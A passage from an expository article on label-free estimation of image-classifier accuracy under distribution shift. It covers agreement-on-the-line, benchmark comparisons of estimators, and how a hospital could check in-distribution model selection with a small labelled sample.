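The hospital has images but no labels. Two classifiers agree on an image if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts. When ID and OOD accuracy lie close to a line on the probit scale, ID and OOD agreement also lie close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies don't form a line, neither do the agreements. The last column of the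 table shows the average error when Baek and colleagues used agreement to estimate OOD accuracy.

| Shift | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| New wildlife cameras | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 5.0 |
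| Camelyon17 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 5.5 |

The simpler of their two estimators works as follows:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on labelled images.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on ID images and on the new images.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, apply its slope and intercept to each model's ID accuracy. If they do not, distrust both the estimates and ID selection.

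Suppose that models A, B and C have ID accuracies of 78%, 82% and 88%.

| Pair | Agreement on ID images | Agreement on new images |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 67.6% |
| A and C | 85% | 73.7% |
| B and C | 90% | 80.3% |

On the probit scale, these pairs lie on a line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3. For model A, the estimated OOD accuracy is Φ(0.9 × 0.77 − 0.3) = 65%. The estimates for B and C are 70% and 78%. (Three pairs are enough to show the arithmetic, but too few to test whether a line fits.)

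This estimator always ranks the models by ID accuracy, because it puts them all on one rising line. It can tell the hospital how much accuracy to expect and whether ID selection is reasonable, but never that a different model would be better. The second estimator can. With z for the probit of an accuracy or agreement, and a for the slope, each pair of models gives one equation:

average z of the two OOD accuracies = z of OOD agreement + a × (average z of the two ID accuracies − z of ID agreement).

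With three or more models, one can solve these equations for the OOD accuracies. A model that disagrees with the others unusually often on the new images gets a lower estimate. This is sensible if the model is wrong, but a model that is right where all the others fail also gets a lower estimate.

The opposite error occurs when models share their mistakes. If every candidate relies on grass to recognise cows, all of them may give the same wrong answer for a cow in a car park, and the high agreement will look like high accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports a form of this problem when one CLIP model was lightly fine-tuned several times. When the runs differed only in the order or selection of training images, they agreed too much on OOD images, which made the estimates too high. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off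 by 36% to 37% of the true accuracy. Starting each run with different random weights in the last layer reduced the error to 15%.

No estimator can avoid such errors on every shift. Two hospitals could have identical X-rays, even though a faint shadow usually means disease at one and is usually harmless at the other. Any method that works from unlabelled images alone must give the same estimate for both. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for the related task of predicting a set of classes that should include the right one. More unlabelled images do not help, but it can help to make an assumption about what the shift leaves unchanged.

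### How label-free estimators compare

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten estimators on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 models. They measured the rank correlation between each estimator's scores and the models' true OOD accuracies. The table shows the four methods that they consider the best overall:

- Thresholded confidence finds a confidence threshold on ID images, then takes the share of OOD images above it as the estimated accuracy.
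- Invariance measures how often a model's answer survives small alterations to the image.
- Agreement is the method of Baek and colleagues.
- Transport compares the predicted classes on the OOD images with the true classes on ID images.

| OOD test set | Thresholded confidence | Invariance | Agreement | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
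| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Later satellite images | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

The estimators do best on shifts such as ImageNet-V2, where in-distribution accuracy is already a good guide, and worst on shifts where a hospital would need an alternative to it. Another estimator, based on how far apart a model's features place the predicted classes, scored 0.75 on Camelyon17 and 0.78 on CheXpert, but only 0.32 on ImageNet-V2. A negative score means that the method tends to prefer the worse models. Without labels, nobody would know which estimator to trust.

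Yu and colleagues attribute the worst results to spurious features. Models can be confidently wrong when they rely on a misleading cue, such as classifying blond men as not blond because most blond people in the training images are women. On PACS, the researchers tested five of the ten methods on each class separately. All five still had positive rank correlations, so a narrow test group alone is not enough to cause the poor results.

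Two features of the comparison limit what the hospital can learn from it. The CheXpert test images all show ill women, so a classifier that labels more images "ill" scores higher, regardless of how well it classifies healthy patients. The main comparison also has no column for ID accuracy, so it does not show whether any estimator would have chosen better models than ID selection. On Camelyon17, a team could at least have seen from the agreement line's poor fit that it should not use the agreement estimates.

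Newer estimators have not removed the problem. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, use a single model's raw class scores to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. On CIFAR-10.2, the two versions of their method had errors of 0.6 and 4.2 points, compared with 4.6 for thresholded confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, thresholded confidence had the smaller error, at 2.3 points compared with 5.1 and 4.2. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses the hospital's problem. It ranks chest X-ray models by training auxiliary classifiers on the new images under opposite assumptions about their labels.

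### What to report, and how to test ID selection

The most useful addition to average ID accuracy is a small labelled sample from the place where the model will be used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a few labelled cartoons. Suppose that, at the new hospital, one candidate alone is right on 12% of images and another alone is right on 4%, so the first is 8 points more accurate. Among 200 images from different patients, those shares are about 24 and 8 images. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred times. A sample this size is too small to separate models that are one point apart, but it can prevent the choice of a much worse model.

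A careful evaluator would also report:

- accuracy for each hospital, camera or known group of images, along with the number of patients or sites behind each figure;
- results for several learning rates and random seeds, and for the original and weight-averaged models as well as the fine-tuned one;
- how many candidates there were, how the team chose among them, and whether it used any labels from the test source;
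- the fit of the agreement line on unlabelled images from the place of use, with estimated accuracies only if the fit is close.

To find out whether ID selection is safe for a given kind of shift, researchers would have to measure the selection loss at many new sites. For hospitals, they could fix in advance a list of the pretrained networks and fine-tuning settings that a real team would consider. At each new hospital, they would use half of the labelled patients to identify the best candidate there, and the other half to measure how far the candidate with the highest ID accuracy falls short of it. If they used the same patients for both steps, chance would inflate the best candidate's lead. They should also compare ID selection with random choice, leave-one-hospital-out selection and the label-free estimators.

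The number of hospitals matters more than the number of images. If ID selection lost less than 2 points at each of 30 randomly chosen hospitals, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it loses 2 points or more at no more than about 10% of similar hospitals. With a single test hospital, as in the usual Camelyon17 set-up, the same calculation only shows that the share of hospitals with such a loss is at most 95%.
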